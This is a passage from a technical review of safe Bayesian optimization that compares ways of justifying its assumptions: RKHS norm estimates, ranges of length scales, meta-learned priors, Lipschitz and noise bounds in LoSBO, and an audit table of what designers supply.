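The theorem also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that produced the true function, and that their approach is essentially Bayesian. The designer still sets the scale of B indirectly, by choosing the range of heights for the random functions. Before any readings, a function built from 500 kernel copies with heights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 has a typical norm of √(500/3), or about 13. With heights from −2 to 2, it would be about 26.

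In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for 2, while the guarantee would have allowed about 20. The test was favourable because these functions were built much like the random functions and had norms between 1 and 10.

The comparisons with SafeOpt are more informative. On an artificial function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs with B = 1 and missed the maximum with B = 25, while the new method found it safely. The researchers then trained policies for six simulated systems and changed the conditions, for instance by adding wind to a lunar landing. The agent had to correct each policy by adding a constant to its actions. The new method improved all six policies without violating the constraint, whereas SafeOpt with a small B often violated it and, in the landing task, crashed the lander. The new method also safely tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials.

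Part of this success comes from estimating a separate norm for small regions around the tried inputs. Safety functions are often roughest at unsafe inputs. For example, suppose a controller multiplies a system's deviation from its target by a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the deviation slowly shrinks toward zero, but with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. A bound that covers both sides of this border makes the agent needlessly cautious on the safe side. But readings from the safe side give little information about how abruptly safety falls at the border, so the random functions have to represent that drop.

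Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm without random functions. They measure the function on increasingly fine grids and compute the norm of the simplest function through each set of points. These norms rise towards the true one, and recent theory describes how quickly for Matérn and similar kernels. The method fits a curve to the rising values and extrapolates to an infinitely fine grid. A second version adds up bounds on all the remaining increases, which gives a slightly higher estimate meant as an upper bound.

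Both versions were very accurate on functions with known norms. The paper says that the second always gave an upper bound, but its results include a sine wave whose estimate, 4.49873, is below the true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible, but it shows that the estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound. The theory is exact only in the limit of infinitely many points.

The method can also reveal a wrong kernel, because the computed norms keep growing instead of levelling off if the function lies outside the assumed space. One test function had a norm of about 1.53 under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the two smoother kernels.

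All this requires exact readings from everywhere, including places that might be unsafe, and grids of up to 6,561 points for just two inputs. A learning robot can't collect such data, but a computer can if the function comes from a simulator or a slow calculation. Wenzel and colleagues estimated the norm of a chemical reactor's controller, which they wanted to replace with a faster approximation, then checked the resulting error bound at 10,000 points and found no violations. A designer who estimates the norm of a simulated safety function this way still has to justify applying it to the real machine.

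### Allowing for a range of length scales

Another approach is to treat the length scale as uncertain. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) start with a probability distribution over length scales and update it with the data. They then find a range that contains the true length scale with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They calculate the standard deviation using the shortest length scale in this range, because it makes the agent least certain about places it hasn't tried. They also enlarge the multiplier on the standard deviation so that the error bound holds for every other length scale in the range.

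The proof assumes that the true function is drawn at random from a GP whose length scale is itself drawn from the designer's distribution. Capone and colleagues see no straightforward way to extend the proof to a fixed function with a norm bound. The designer no longer has to know B or the exact length scale, but has to accept a guarantee about an average over possible functions.

The theorem's multiplier is also very large. Suppose the agent has a single reading of 1 with a noise level of 0.1, the length scale lies between 1 and 2, and a multiplier of 2 would be enough for any one length scale. The theorem's multiplier is then √2 × (2 + 20), or about 31, where the 20 covers possible differences between the predictions from different length scales. Designers can reduce the 20 if they verify that these predictions hardly differ.

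In their experiments, Capone and colleagues replaced the theoretical factor with a constant that amounts to about 1.4 standard deviations in their formula. The comparison therefore tests the idea of using a short length scale, not the guarantee. The table shows how often test readings fell outside the error bounds:

| Data | Training readings | Range of length scales | Single best-fitting length scale |
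|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19% | 41% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 35% | 48% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 1% | 4% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 1% | 97% |

The robot arm results are strong evidence against trusting a single fitted length scale, even with plenty of data. Using a range of length scales helped on every data set, but an error rate of 35% is far too high for safety. The researchers also chose training and test points at random from the same data. An agent that expands its safe set has a harder task because it must predict outside the region it has sampled.

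### Learning the prior from earlier machines

A company that has tuned many similar robots can use their data to choose the prior for the next one. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a program uses earlier tasks to improve how it learns a new one. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021) warn that existing meta-learning methods are often grossly overconfident, and propose F-PACOH to make the uncertainty estimates more reliable (*Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*).

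*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), builds on F-PACOH. It uses existing data to measure how reliable each candidate prior's uncertainty estimates are, then searches for a prior that is both safe and informative. In tests on artificial functions and a high-precision positioning system, the learned priors helped safe methods improve faster while remaining safe.

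The added assumption is that the new machine resembles the earlier ones. *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) notes that transferring knowledge between tasks always requires some assumption about how they are connected. *On Provably Robust Meta-Bayesian Optimization* (2022) proves that its algorithms eventually perform well even if all the earlier tasks were unlike the new one. That guarantee covers regret but not safety, since a misleading prior could still cause an early crash that later good performance can't undo.

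Even when the machines are similar, the designer may need data from many of them to choose L. Suppose the designer knows the steepest slope of the safety function for each of n earlier machines and uses the largest of these slopes as L. If the new machine is no more likely than any other to have the largest slope, the chance that L is too low is at most 1/(n + 1). Bringing this limit below 1% takes at least 100 earlier machines. The calculation doesn't apply if the new machine carries a heavier tool than all the others.

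### Relying on L and a noise limit

LoSBO avoids the kernel problem because its safety depends only on L and the noise limit E. Fiedler and colleagues compared it with Real-β-SafeOpt under correct and incorrect GP assumptions. LoSBO performed better even when Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct kernel, norm and noise level, probably because LoSBO could use β = 2, a value too optimistic to rely on for safety but useful for exploring. Real-β-SafeOpt also seemed to lose more performance than LoSBO when the length scale was four times too long. A version of LoSBO that needs no grid did slightly worse than the original but better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

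These tests favoured LoSBO because they used an L calculated from the true function, which an engineer would not know, and never one that was too low. The results show that LoSBO tolerates a wrong kernel, but not how well it would perform with a guessed L.

Tokmak and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that L and the noise limit are both unknown in practice and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. This is a fair point about estimating from data. But for a kernel such as the squared-exponential, a norm bound B implies a Lipschitz constant, so anyone who can justify B and the length scale can also justify an L. Some engineers can also justify an L from physics without knowing B. L is therefore safer to rely on, though a wrong L is just as dangerous as a wrong B.

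The noise limit E is the more demanding part of LoSBO's assumptions, because normally distributed errors have no limit. If their standard deviation is 0.1 and the designer sets E = 0.3, each reading has about a 0.13% chance of being too high by more than E. Over 100 readings, the chance of at least one such error is about 13%. Setting E = 0.5 reduces that 13% to about 1 in 35,000, but the seed then needs a larger margin. Fiedler and colleagues note that E can also vary with place and time, so the agent doesn't have to be cautious everywhere when a sensor is unreliable in only one area.

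### An audit of the supplied knowledge

Before the agent starts, its designers can ask who vouches for each assumption they supplied, what observation would refute it, and whether anyone could make that observation safely.

| Item | Who can vouch for it | What would refute it | Can anyone observe this safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safe set | Operators who have used it, or a tested simulator | A violation inside the set | Not on the real machine, but a small margin is a warning |
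| Lipschitz constant L | Engineers who know the physics | Two readings that differ by more than L times their distance plus 2E | Only inside the safe set |
| Noise limit E | The sensor's maker | Two readings at the same input that differ by more than 2E | Yes, at the seed |
| Kernel and length scale | People with data from similar machines | Readings outside the predicted range | Only inside the safe set |
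| Norm bound B | Hardly anyone, except for a simulated function | Readings that no function with norm B or less can fit | Only inside the safe set |
| Known effects of moves | Engineers who have tested the vehicle | A move that ends in an unexpected place | Yes, where every place it might end is safe |
| Backup policy and its region | Control engineers with a good model | A state in the region from which the policy fails | Only if something else can catch the failure |
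| Simulator's error bound | The people who built and tested the simulator | A real outcome outside the predicted range | Only while a safe policy is running |

The designers should test the seed and the noise limit E first, because they need both to interpret later readings. If E is wrong, readings from a faulty sensor can make the safety function look steep. Repeated readings at the seed are easy to take, but they test the sensor only under the conditions there.

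Two readings are sometimes enough to show that the designers' assumptions can't all be true. Suppose the length scale is 1, the norm bound B is 1.5, and the agent reads 1 at one input and 0 at another half a unit away, each with an error of at most 0.1. Any function that fits both readings has a norm of at least about 1.7, which exceeds B. The designers can't tell from these readings whether B, the length scale or the noise limit is wrong. Until they find out, the agent should stop expanding its safe set.

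An agent is more likely to get such a warning in time if it takes smaller steps than its rule allows. In the earlier example, an agent that used L = 2 when the true constant was 4 could go from a safety value of 0.6 to −0.6 in one permitted step of 0.3. If it moves only 0.1, the value is still at least 0.2, and if the function does fall that steeply, accurate readings will show that L = 2 is too low. A step of 0.1 from a safety value of 0.6 is safe for any true constant up to 6. However, the designers still have to assume an upper limit on the true constant, and small steps don't protect the agent where the safety value drops abruptly.

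A backup policy is harder to test because a failed test may cause the accident the policy is meant to prevent. In a laboratory, someone can start the pendulum closer and closer to the edge of the region where the policy is supposed to work, and catch it if it falls. For a rover on Mars, engineers have to run the test on Earth, with a copy of the rover and sand that they hope is similar enough to the sand on Mars.
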